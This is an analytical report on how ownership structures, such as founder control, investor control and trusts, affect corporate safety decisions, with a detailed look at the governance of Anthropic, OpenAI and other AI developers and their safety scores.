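In a town of *N* people, someone who owns 1/*N* of the company supports prevention whenever the total harm, *H*, is greater than the cost of preventing it, *C*. This is also the best rule for society. If the town has 1,000 people, an owner with a 10% stake supports prevention only if *H* is more than 100 times *C*.

This theory assumes that shareholders care only about their own gains and losses and that their votes decide what the company does. In practice, small shareholders seldom vote on how much to spend on pollution control, and a private owner may care about neighbours. The theory is still useful as a warning that a founder with a large stake who cares only about personal gain would want less protection for the public than a small shareholder would.

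American coal mines provide stronger evidence, because researchers can observe the same mine under different owners. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) used data on 4,257 mines to study what happened when a listed company bought a mine or the mine's owner went public. Violations involving unlikely accidents rose by almost 57%, while those involving the most likely accidents did not rise. Deaths increased roughly fourfold relative to the average for all mines. The mines also produced about 13% more coal per hour of work, and the extra violations were concentrated in the mines where productivity rose most.

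The effects appeared only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggested that shareholders cannot easily tell bad luck from bad management, so managers who fear dismissal take risks that will probably go unnoticed. When the government moved inspection offices further away, violations increased at listed companies' mines but not at privately held ones.

Companies did not buy mines at random, and they may have picked ones they expected to work more intensively. But safety had not been getting worse before the ownership changed, and the comparison controls for each mine's location and geology. Of the evidence on investors, this is the most worrying for AI, because the precautions that suffered were those against rare and severe accidents, and a company can look safe for years after cutting them.

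Disclosure may reduce the problem. Gilje and Wittry cited earlier research that found that mines became safer but less productive after a law required listed companies to include mine safety records in their financial reports.

### Powerful chief executives and variable results

Differences in average safety are little help in judging how much individual companies differ from the average. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira tested whether results vary more when one person makes the main decisions. They used data from 1992 to 1999 on 336 large American companies and measured a chief executive's power in three ways: whether he had founded the company, whether he was the only manager on the board, and whether he also held other top titles.

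The reasoning is that a group has to compromise, so its decisions are less extreme. Suppose one executive would mistakenly approve an unsafe product 20% of the time. If two such executives judge independently and both must agree, they would approve it only 4% of the time. A group also rejects more safe products. If each executive would approve a safe product 90% of the time, both would approve it only 81% of the time. The benefit depends on independent judgement, so it would shrink if a founder had chosen colleagues who always agreed with him.

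Adams and colleagues found that having a founder as chief executive raised the volatility of a company's monthly share returns by about 22% of the average level and made its profits relative to assets vary more. Returns also differed more among companies with powerful chief executives, a group that included both the best and the worst performers.

A 22% rise in volatility can increase measured forecasting error by more than 22%, because the Brier score and similar measures square each error. A forecaster who always predicted the average return would have a squared error about 49% larger for a company with a founder in charge than for one without.

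The effect was almost entirely confined to industries where managers have a lot of discretion. It was close to zero in industries such as oil refining, where regulation, expensive equipment or uniform products leave executives fewer choices. AI developers probably belong with the first group, since few laws govern what they build or when they release it. Detailed safety rules could therefore make founder-led developers behave more alike.

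Whether the chief executive helped choose new directors made no difference to volatility. This is a problem for forecasts based only on formal control, because the right to fill a board may matter less than who takes part in the decisions. For example, a founder could hold most of the votes but leave safety decisions to a careful committee, or hold few votes and make those decisions alone.

The research is a limited guide to AI safety. It measured financial results rather than accidents. Founders were in charge in only 9% of the yearly records, and many of them lacked the votes to control their companies. Volatile companies might also keep their founders longer, although Adams and colleagues adjusted for age, size and industry and concluded that the evidence was consistent with power causing the variability. They chose companies that were large in 1998, so they would have missed founders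 whose companies had already failed, which probably made the measured effect too small.

A company's performance also influences whether its founder stays in charge. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance*, noted that earlier research had largely ignored this. To separate cause from effect, they used the number of founders each company had and the proportion who had died, because both affect whether a founder is still available to run it.

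### How much depends on the person

Research suggests that individual leaders strongly influence companies' social responsibility scores, which rate matters such as treatment of staff and the environment. Davidson and colleagues found that the identity of the chief executive accounted for 59% of the variation in these scores and the identity of the company for 23%. Companies whose chief executives had materialistic tastes scored lower. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, in *How Much Influence Do CEOs Have on Company Actions and Outcomes?*, studied more than 1,000 American companies and also concluded that chief executives have considerable influence, according to Wealth and Society.

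These percentages could overstate a leader's influence. Fitza (2016) argued in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that similar research on financial performance had attributed the effects of chance to chief executives. For example, a chief executive who serves for three lucky years can appear to have caused the good results. Luck affects social responsibility scores less than it affects profits, but if a leader has worked at only one company, it is still hard to separate the leader's effect from the company's.

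High scores for social responsibility may not mean much either. *The impact of CEO power and institutional discretion on CSR investment* found that powerful chief executives with more freedom pursued exaggerated social programmes to improve their own reputations, partly because they did not necessarily bear the cost. A founder could spend generously on visible safety research and still refuse to delay a release. Someone forecasting release decisions should give more weight to past delays than to the research budget.

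### Founder control over time

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), by the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, argues that the case for letting founders keep control through dual-class shares weakens with time. A founder's special knowledge may be valuable when a company joins the stock market but much less valuable decades later, when the business has changed. Founders also tend to sell shares while keeping their votes, so they lose less money when they make mistakes. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that unequal voting rights should expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

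In October 2018, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked the main American stock exchanges to require such time limits. Fisch and Solomon, in *The Problem of Sunsets*, questioned fixed limits because one founder may still be the best person to lead a company after 15 years, while another may have become a liability after three. Sharfman (2018), in *A Private Ordering Defense of a Company's Right to Use Dual Class*, defended companies' freedom to choose their own voting arrangements, arguing that investors who dislike the terms can refuse to buy the shares or offer less for them.

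This debate is mainly about what is good for shareholders. People whom a company might harm are not party to the bargain that Sharfman defended, and a lower share price doesn't compensate them. A time limit on a founder's extra votes would also affect forecasts, apart from any effect on the company's value. If the votes expire in 2033, an outsider knows when investors will gain the power to abandon the founder's promises. Without a limit, the change may come when the founder dies, retires or sells, which is much harder to predict.

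### Families and company crises

Founders sometimes pass control to relatives, whose aims may differ from those of both the founder and outside investors. A family that wants to keep a business for its grandchildren may accept lower profits to avoid losing control. It may also avoid risks that could ruin the company, since most of the family's wealth is often invested there. These motives would make a family company steadier than one run by an ambitious founder, even if the same number of people held the votes in each.

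The coal mines provide some indirect evidence on safety. Gilje and Wittry found that the move to a listed owner affected safety only at mines near the owner's headquarters. They suggested that private owners who live near a mine care about their workers and their standing in the community. Many of these owners may be families, but the study compared private companies with listed ones, so it can't separate the effect of family control from that of living nearby. Local ties also wouldn't protect most of the people an AI model could harm, who may live in other countries and never meet its developer.

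*Crisis Reveals Character* (Ahrens, 2025) used three decades of data on American companies trying to recover from poor performance. It proposed that founders and founding families shape the response to a crisis in different ways, and that the outcomes differ from those in normal times. If so, a company's record in profitable years is weak evidence that it will keep its promises when they become expensive in a downturn.

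### Forecasting what a founder will do

Outsiders are uncertain about a founder because founders differ from one another and because each founder's conduct changes over time. Studying a founder's record reduces the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the percentage of its budget that a developer will spend on safety next year. Developers' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point among investor-driven developers and 3 points among founder-controlled ones. Each developer's yearly spending also varies around its own average, with a standard deviation of 1 point if it is investor-driven and 1.2 points if it is founder-controlled. These numbers are illustrative, though the 1.2-point figure reflects the extra volatility that Adams and colleagues found in share returns. The table shows the average squared error of the best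 forecast.

| Controller | With no record of the developer | With a long record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | 1² + 1² = 2 | 1² = 1 |
| Founder | 3² + 1.2² = 10.44 | 1.2² = 1.44 |

Without a record, the forecast for the founder-controlled developer is more than five times worse. A long record removes most of the disadvantage.

A founder who controls a company can keep or break a safety promise regardless of what its investors want. If a rival releases a dangerous model and a developer's profits fall, investors who can replace the chief executive may force him to abandon a promised pause. A founder such as Zuckerberg, whose votes protect him from dismissal, could accept the lower profits and keep the promise. But if he changed his mind, the other shareholders could not outvote him, even if they all wanted the pause to continue.

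Investor control gives outsiders more warning that a company may break a commitment. Falling profits, a disappointing earnings forecast or a campaign to replace directors would suggest that a costly commitment was at risk. A founder might drop a commitment because of a private conversation or a new belief about the technology, and outsiders might learn of the change only when the model was released.

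## What charters, trusts and agreements let each controller do

Charters, trust agreements and deals with regulators set out how much power a founder, trustee or investor has over a developer. The most important powers for safety are the power to stop a model's release, the power to remove the person who decides on releases, and the power to change the rules that assign these two powers. Anyone who can change those rules without anyone else's consent can usually escape the limits the rules impose.

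The table shows who holds each power at five developers in December 2026. Courts and regulators can limit all of them.

| Developer | Who can stop a release | Who can remove that person | Who can change the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The chief executive, or the board above him | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven directors | The founders on most matters; changes to the trust need wider agreement |
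| OpenAI | The chief executive, or the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation, through the directors it appoints | The Foundation, within limits agreed with regulators |
| Google DeepMind | Its own managers or Alphabet's | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can elect together | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody without Zuckerberg's votes | Zuckerberg |
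| xAI | Musk | Nobody without Musk's votes | Musk |

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus lists five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. Anthropic went ahead with the sale the next month, pricing 980 million Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
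| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The trust chooses directors but does not run the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. Trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. Those directors would then have to order the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop it, or dismiss him. That could take weeks, while a company can release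 a finished model in a day. The trust is therefore better placed to change Anthropic's general direction than to block one model.

The trust's existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. One of the five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Zinner also notes that filling one of the trust's four board seats requires an additional approval. The trust may therefore be able to fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

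The trustees have more experience running institutions than testing AI models. Lichtenberg lists them as Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) called the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Trustees without technical experience can still ask hard questions, but they need someone else to tell them when a test result is alarming.

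The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law professor, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### The founders' single share

Founders at other technology companies usually keep control through shares with ten votes each. If a founder owns all the ten-vote shares, and they make up a fraction *s* of the company, the founder's part of the vote is

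*v* = 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*).

Such a founder needs just over 9% of the company to hold half the votes. A 13.5% stake gives 61% of the votes, which is about what Zuckerberg has at Meta. This control weakens as the founder sells shares or the company issues new ones.

Anthropic's Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many shares the company issues or the founders sell. Lichtenberg observed that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say over the controlling vote. The seven founders each have about 240 million Class A shares, which by a rough calculation add up to a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company between them.

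At that point, a pause that cost Anthropic $10 billion would cost the founders only about $200 million. Jensen and Meckling's reasoning implies that the founders' personal views would then shape the company more, and profit less. A costly pause would be more likely if the founders believed it was necessary, but they could also more easily spend the company's money on a race they wanted to win.

The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree on how to vote the share. Otherwise, its votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders. Suppose 70% of Class A votes favour a proposal. If the founders unite against it, it receives 70% of 49.9%, or about 35% of the total, and fails. If they can't agree, it receives 70% and passes. Outside shareholders therefore cannot defeat united founders, but they may decide the result when the founders are divided.

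The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Unlike the fixed time limits Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed, this rule sets no date, but outsiders can count the departures. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until the share disappears, and the trust to run it afterwards.

Employees have a smaller role. Their Class E shares let them vote on specified protections, but not in ordinary elections or on routine shareholder business. However, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An outsider forecasting the outcome of a dispute between the trustees and the founders would therefore need to know which side the employees would take.

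### What changed before the share sale

Anthropic's founders acquired most of this power in a few months. In August 2026, the company was preparing to give its leaders extra votes for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. It then asked its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that, without the extra votes, the founders' combined stake would have given them limited voting power after the IPO.

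The trust had held the right to elect four directors since February. The larger changes affected the other three seats and the power to overrule the trust.

| Matter | Before the share sale | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors the trust elects | Four of seven | Four of seven |
| The other three directors | Chosen by shareholders, with one seat for holders of preferred shares | Chosen by the general vote, in which the founders have a majority |
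| Extra votes for the founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| Overruling the trust | A large supermajority of shareholders | The founders together with the employees, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The old supermajority was deliberately hard to reach. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis of the company's charter, quotes two ways of meeting it. One required approval from the holders of the founders' voting shares, at least half of the Series A preferred shares (held by an early group of investors) and at least 75% of the other voting preferred shares. The other required 85% of all the general votes, so investors could use it without the founders only if the founders held no more than 15%. The analysis does not determine whether these were the rules Anthropic had described publicly, because a separate agreement also governs the trust.

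The trust's designers intended the supermajority needed to overrule it to grow as the trustees gained experience and the technology became more powerful, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The article calls the trust "a kind of modest experiment".

Stokel-Walker reports that further changes need substantial agreement from several parties, so they would be difficult. But the same could have been said of the old structure, and the shareholders agreed to replace it when a stock market listing was in prospect. An outsider who read the charter in July 2026 would have been wrong by November about who could choose three of the directors. A forecast that depends on a charter should allow for the chance that the people who can amend it will, particularly before a large fundraising.

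### Contracts that give suppliers influence

Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, but their Class N shares give them almost no votes. Zinner lists seven companies that bought more Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public one: Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC's investment arm. Five of them already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

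The suppliers' contracts with Anthropic give them rights that their shares do not. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Other terms link payments to chip deliveries or set out what happens if Anthropic does not pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

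Anthropic's contracts with suppliers raise the cost of a pause. The company has committed to pay roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic would still owe these bills while it delayed a model to wait for better safeguards, and missing a revenue target could reduce the money available to pay them. In the model of a pledge, this increases *C*, the cost of keeping the promise, whatever the trustees and founders want.

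The share sale eased the problem for a time. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from it, more than the first year's commitments. It had also received $12.5 billion in cash from previously conditional financing by Google and AMD. Anthropic therefore looks able to afford a pause of a few months, but not one of several years.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

An outside party helps enforce the rules at OpenAI. Because the business grew out of a charity, its October 2025 restructuring into a public benefit corporation controlled by the Foundation was a matter for the attorneys general of California and Delaware. California's attorney general agreed not to object on certain conditions, which OpenAI accepted in a signed memorandum.

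Under the memorandum, the Foundation can still appoint and remove every director of the business. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This is a residual right in Grossman and Hart's sense, because the committee can hold back a model that shows a dangerous ability OpenAI's safety framework does not mention. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over individual releases.

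Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, describe further protections in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They report that the Foundation can veto major transactions, and that the directors of the business must ignore investors' interests entirely when they decide on safety and security. An OpenAI director who voted for an expensive delay on safety grounds would therefore have a strong answer to an investor's complaint.

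The main criticism is that the same people sit on both boards. By May 2026, the Foundation had appointed all but one of its directors to the board of the business, according to Fried and Reiter. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement offered stronger protection than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have given out grants.

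OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the boards. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board. He attends the business's board as a non-voting observer, which could help the Foundation hear about a dangerous release in time to stop it. But he and Kolter cannot outvote the rest of the Foundation's board, and that board presumably decides who sits on the committee.

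The memorandum is harder to abandon than an ordinary company policy because OpenAI signed it with a public official who can object if the company breaks it. Fried and Reiter think that OpenAI's origins as a regulated nonprofit made it difficult to reduce its guardians' power even when it tried. North and Weingast thought this kind of limit made a ruler's promises believable. The limit's strength depends on whether future attorneys general take an interest and can see what is happening inside the company.

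A year after the memorandum, outsiders can name who has the power to halt a release, but they have little basis for judging how closely those people examine each model or how often they ask for changes. Aprill said it was "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law doesn't require it to publish much.

### Founders who can outvote everyone else

The rules are simpler at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds 61% of the votes and can defeat any shareholder vote to remove him. He is also the chief executive, so he both decides on releases and controls whether he can be dismissed. Musk has a similar position at xAI's parent, SpaceX.

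Page and Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so if they disagreed, neither could win without support from other shareholders. They are also less directly involved in release decisions. Google DeepMind's managers would normally make those decisions, and Alphabet's executives could overrule them long before either founder had to vote.

None of these companies has a trust or foundation that can overrule the founders on safety grounds. A founder can set up a safety committee or adopt a public purpose, but can usually undo either. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI, for example, gave up its benefit-corporation status in May 2024 but still claimed it in court a year later.

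The false claim may have been carelessness rather than an attempt to deceive. Either way, an outsider who relied on the court documents would have believed that xAI's directors still had a legal duty to consider the public. Anyone could have checked the company's registration, but few had a reason to. Anthropic is now a listed company and would have to tell investors if it changed its legal form, so it could not drop its public purpose as quietly.

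### Guardians who do too much

Critics usually fear that bodies such as Anthropic's trust will do too little. Trustees have no financial reason to pursue the mission, and founders, investors and staff who own shares may press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter accept this, but argue that the people guarding a company's mission may also do too much. Nobody can dismiss them for a bad decision, and the mission is too vague for anyone to reward them for pursuing it well. So they could damage the company and still set back their own cause.

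Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker known for its progressive politics. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to hold only two of the 11 board seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand.

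For about 20 years, the two sides kept their disputes private. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, Unilever dropped the plan after the board objected.

The arrangement broke down in July 2021. The board decided, over Unilever's objections, to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the board opposed sales in Israeli-controlled territory outside Israel's 1967 borders. Seven US states then sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). An activist investor intervened, the board and Unilever went to court, and Unilever's chief executive resigned. In 2022, despite the board's opposition, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories.

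Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 nearly destroyed the business and ended with most of the directors leaving. They argue that the episode may have made OpenAI less safe, because some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. They think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk of a similar crisis.

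Fried and Reiter's account also explains why the Danish research on foundation-owned companies may be a poor guide to AI. Novo Nordisk's foundation and the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey have missions that fit well with investors' interests. Bosch and Patagonia have mission-driven owners but no outside investors to conflict with them. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

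Three companies are too few to show how often guardians fail, and Fried and Reiter do not claim that they always do. An independent review of OpenAI's crisis found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, led to the dismissal. If so, the episode is weaker evidence about guardians who pursue a mission too zealously. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during its dispute, but the dispute may not have caused the loss, because a company of that size can lose as much for many other reasons. Fried also has a personal link to the subject, because he was an expert witness in a related arbitration.

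The Ben & Jerry's dispute may have arisen more from the board's vague mandate than from investors' inability to dismiss directors. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which included sustainable farming and opposition to growth hormones, and that it hardly met the charter's requirement to be "nonpartisan". A narrower mandate might have prevented the dispute without letting investors dismiss the board. OpenAI's committee has a narrower subject than Ben & Jerry's board did, but people can still disagree widely about what safety requires.

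Ben & Jerry's directors were also less secure than their charter suggested. Unilever bypassed them in 2022 without removing anyone. On paper, only her fellow directors could remove the chair, Anuradha Mittal. But in December 2025, after Unilever had spun off its ice cream business, Ben & Jerry's ousted her as it introduced new term limits.

The case shows that a guardian's past restraint can mislead forecasters. At the start of 2021, a forecaster might have known only that Ben & Jerry's had gone 20 years without an open break. A standard rule for rare events adds one to the number of breaks and two to the number of years, so the forecaster would have put the chance of a break that year at 1 in 22, or about 5%. Knowing who was on the board would have helped more. Mittal had become chair in 2018 and increasingly focused on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and in July 2020 the board told managers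 to plan an end to sales in the settlements.

### The investors' "kill switch"

Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic was much less likely to suffer such a crisis because a supermajority of its shareholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They called this power a "kill switch". It should deter trustees from ruining the company, and it lets investors remove them if they try. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

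Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026, before the founders had their special share. Outside investors can no longer win a general shareholder vote against united founders, even if all the investors vote the same way. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, the founders and employees now have the power that Fried and Reiter attributed to investors. The table compares how three disputes might end.

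| Dispute | Before the share sale | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors want to end the trust, and the founders defend it | Investors could succeed with a large enough supermajority | Investors fail |
| The founders and employees want to overrule the trust | They would also need many investors | They can do it together |
| Investors want to end the trust, and the founders are divided | Depends on how many founders join the investors | The founders' share may follow the public vote, which helps investors |

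Fried and Reiter's argument therefore holds only in part. The trustees still have a reason not to act rashly, because somebody could overrule them. But investors have lost much of their protection against a costly decision that the founders and the trust both support, such as a long pause. For investors, this raises the risk that Anthropic will do "too much", though the public might welcome a pause that investors would have prevented.

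The risk that the trustees will do too little has also changed. Under the old rules, they could expect to survive a quarrel with the founders as long as enough investors stayed neutral. Now the founders, who run the company and are the people most likely to disagree with the trustees about a release, need only the employees' help to overrule them. Employees who own shares may not be neutral. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* article arguing that such employees care more about profit than about a company's social mission. OpenAI's staff helped defeat its board in 2023, and Anthropic's new structure gives employees a formal role in any similar dispute.

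Someone forecasting Anthropic's decisions should therefore pay most attention to the founders, at least while they agree. The trust matters more if the founders disagree, if employees side with the trustees, or once enough founders have left.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two developers can do much for the public. If one company gives up a profitable but dangerous product, a rival without guardians can sell it instead. They expect few companies to install guardians voluntarily unless investors can remove them. This suggests that someone who fully understood Anthropic's charter could still predict little about how the industry as a whole will behave.

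### Whether anyone will use these powers

Someone with the legal power to stop a dangerous release can do so only if they learn of the danger in time, decide to act and get their decision carried out. Suppose, for illustration, that a committee has an 80% chance of hearing about a dangerous model before its release, a 50% chance of then deciding to stop it, and an 80% chance of getting that decision carried out. Its chance of preventing the release is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 32%, so a committee with full legal authority could still fail most of the time.

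Charters and agreements are most useful for judging whether the committee's decision would stand. They also help somewhat in judging whether it would hear of the danger. If an observer such as Christiano raised the chance of its hearing from 80% to 95%, the overall chance would rise to 38%. Persuading the committee to act in 75% of cases instead of 50% would raise the overall chance to 48%, but outsiders can't learn from a charter how willing its members are to act. People who expect to be overruled may not try, so a weak legal position can reduce the chance that the committee acts as well as the chance that its decision stands.

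Past use of a power is an imperfect guide to this willingness. A safety committee that has never halted a release might be inattentive, or managers might have fixed every problem because they knew the committee would object. The Waterbury factory stayed open without a public fight, so a count of public conflicts would have missed the board's influence. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how many changes its safety committee requested before each major release and how many of those the company made.

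## Comparisons of how AI developers have scored on safety

Legal documents show who could hold back a dangerous model, but they reveal little about what developers do. Researchers have tried to compare conduct by scoring many developers against the same list of practices. The nonprofit-governed developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored highest in the two main comparisons, but it is less clear that they did so because of who controls them.

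### Sixteen companies and their White House commitments

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined them later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all 16 had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. A company scored 1 only if its own public documents showed that, by the end of 2024, it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

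| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 3 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
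| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Study risks to society, including to privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to problems such as climate change, and educate workers and the public | 3 | 35% |

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the scoring ended.

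Some points were easy to earn. Every company scored for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. Eight companies that made no models for producing sound or images still got full marks for labelling such content. Anthropic was one of them, but leaving out the four labelling indicators would lower its total only from 80% to 77%.

A zero is harder to interpret, because it could mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues' text and tables are also inconsistent about whether Palantir, a data analysis company, earned any points for protecting weights. The average for that commitment is 17% without those points and 23% with them.

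The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. These two findings are almost the same, because all six forum members were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, did not join the forum and scored 37%.

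Forum members earned credit for belonging to a group that shares information about risks, but this was only one of the 30 indicators, worth about 3 percentage points. The forum's published guidance on meeting such commitments may also have helped them. Or the companies building the most powerful models may have had more safety work to report, regardless of membership.

### The same scores by type of controller

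The table sorts the companies by controller, based on their voting arrangements at the end of 2024. The totals come from the tables of Wang and colleagues, who did not sort the companies this way.

| Controller | Companies | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit or trust | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80% | 82% |
| Founders | Google 77%, Meta 67%, Palantir 47% | 63% |
| Dispersed shareholders | Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Adobe 37%, Apple 13% | 49% |
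| Private owners, with control unclear | Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Inflection 37%, Stability AI 37% | 39% |

The order of the first three groups fits the theory that AI developers are least safe when investors control them. But the investor-driven companies' scores span 60 points, so shareholder control is a weak predictor of a company's score.

Forum membership predicts the companies' scores better than the type of controller does. The type of controller accounts for about 50% of the variation in the 16 scores, measured by squared differences from the average. Sorting the companies at random into four groups of the same sizes would account for about 20%. Forum membership accounts for 75% with only two groups, and adding the type of controller raises this to just 79%.

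The differences between controllers are also smaller among the forum's members. The nonprofit-governed developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged 82%, founder-controlled Google and Meta 72%, and investor-controlled Microsoft and Amazon 70%. The gap between the founder-controlled and investor-controlled pairs is half an indicator. OpenAI and Anthropic led the other pairs by three or four indicators, two of which concern dangerous models directly. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for every danger named in the commitments, and only they had agreed to give a US government institute access to their models for testing.

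OpenAI and Anthropic also differ from the other four members in earning most of their income from AI models. The others had large businesses in advertising, software or retail long before they sold chatbots. A company that specialises in AI might publish more about its models whoever controls it. No specialist AI company with ordinary investor control belonged to the forum, so these scores cannot separate the effect of control from that of specialisation.

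### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

Seven outside experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The experts included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, up to June 3, 2026. The experts graded the domains they knew about and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators.

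The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, on a scale from 0 points for an F to 4 for an A, and then averaged the six domains. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
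| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

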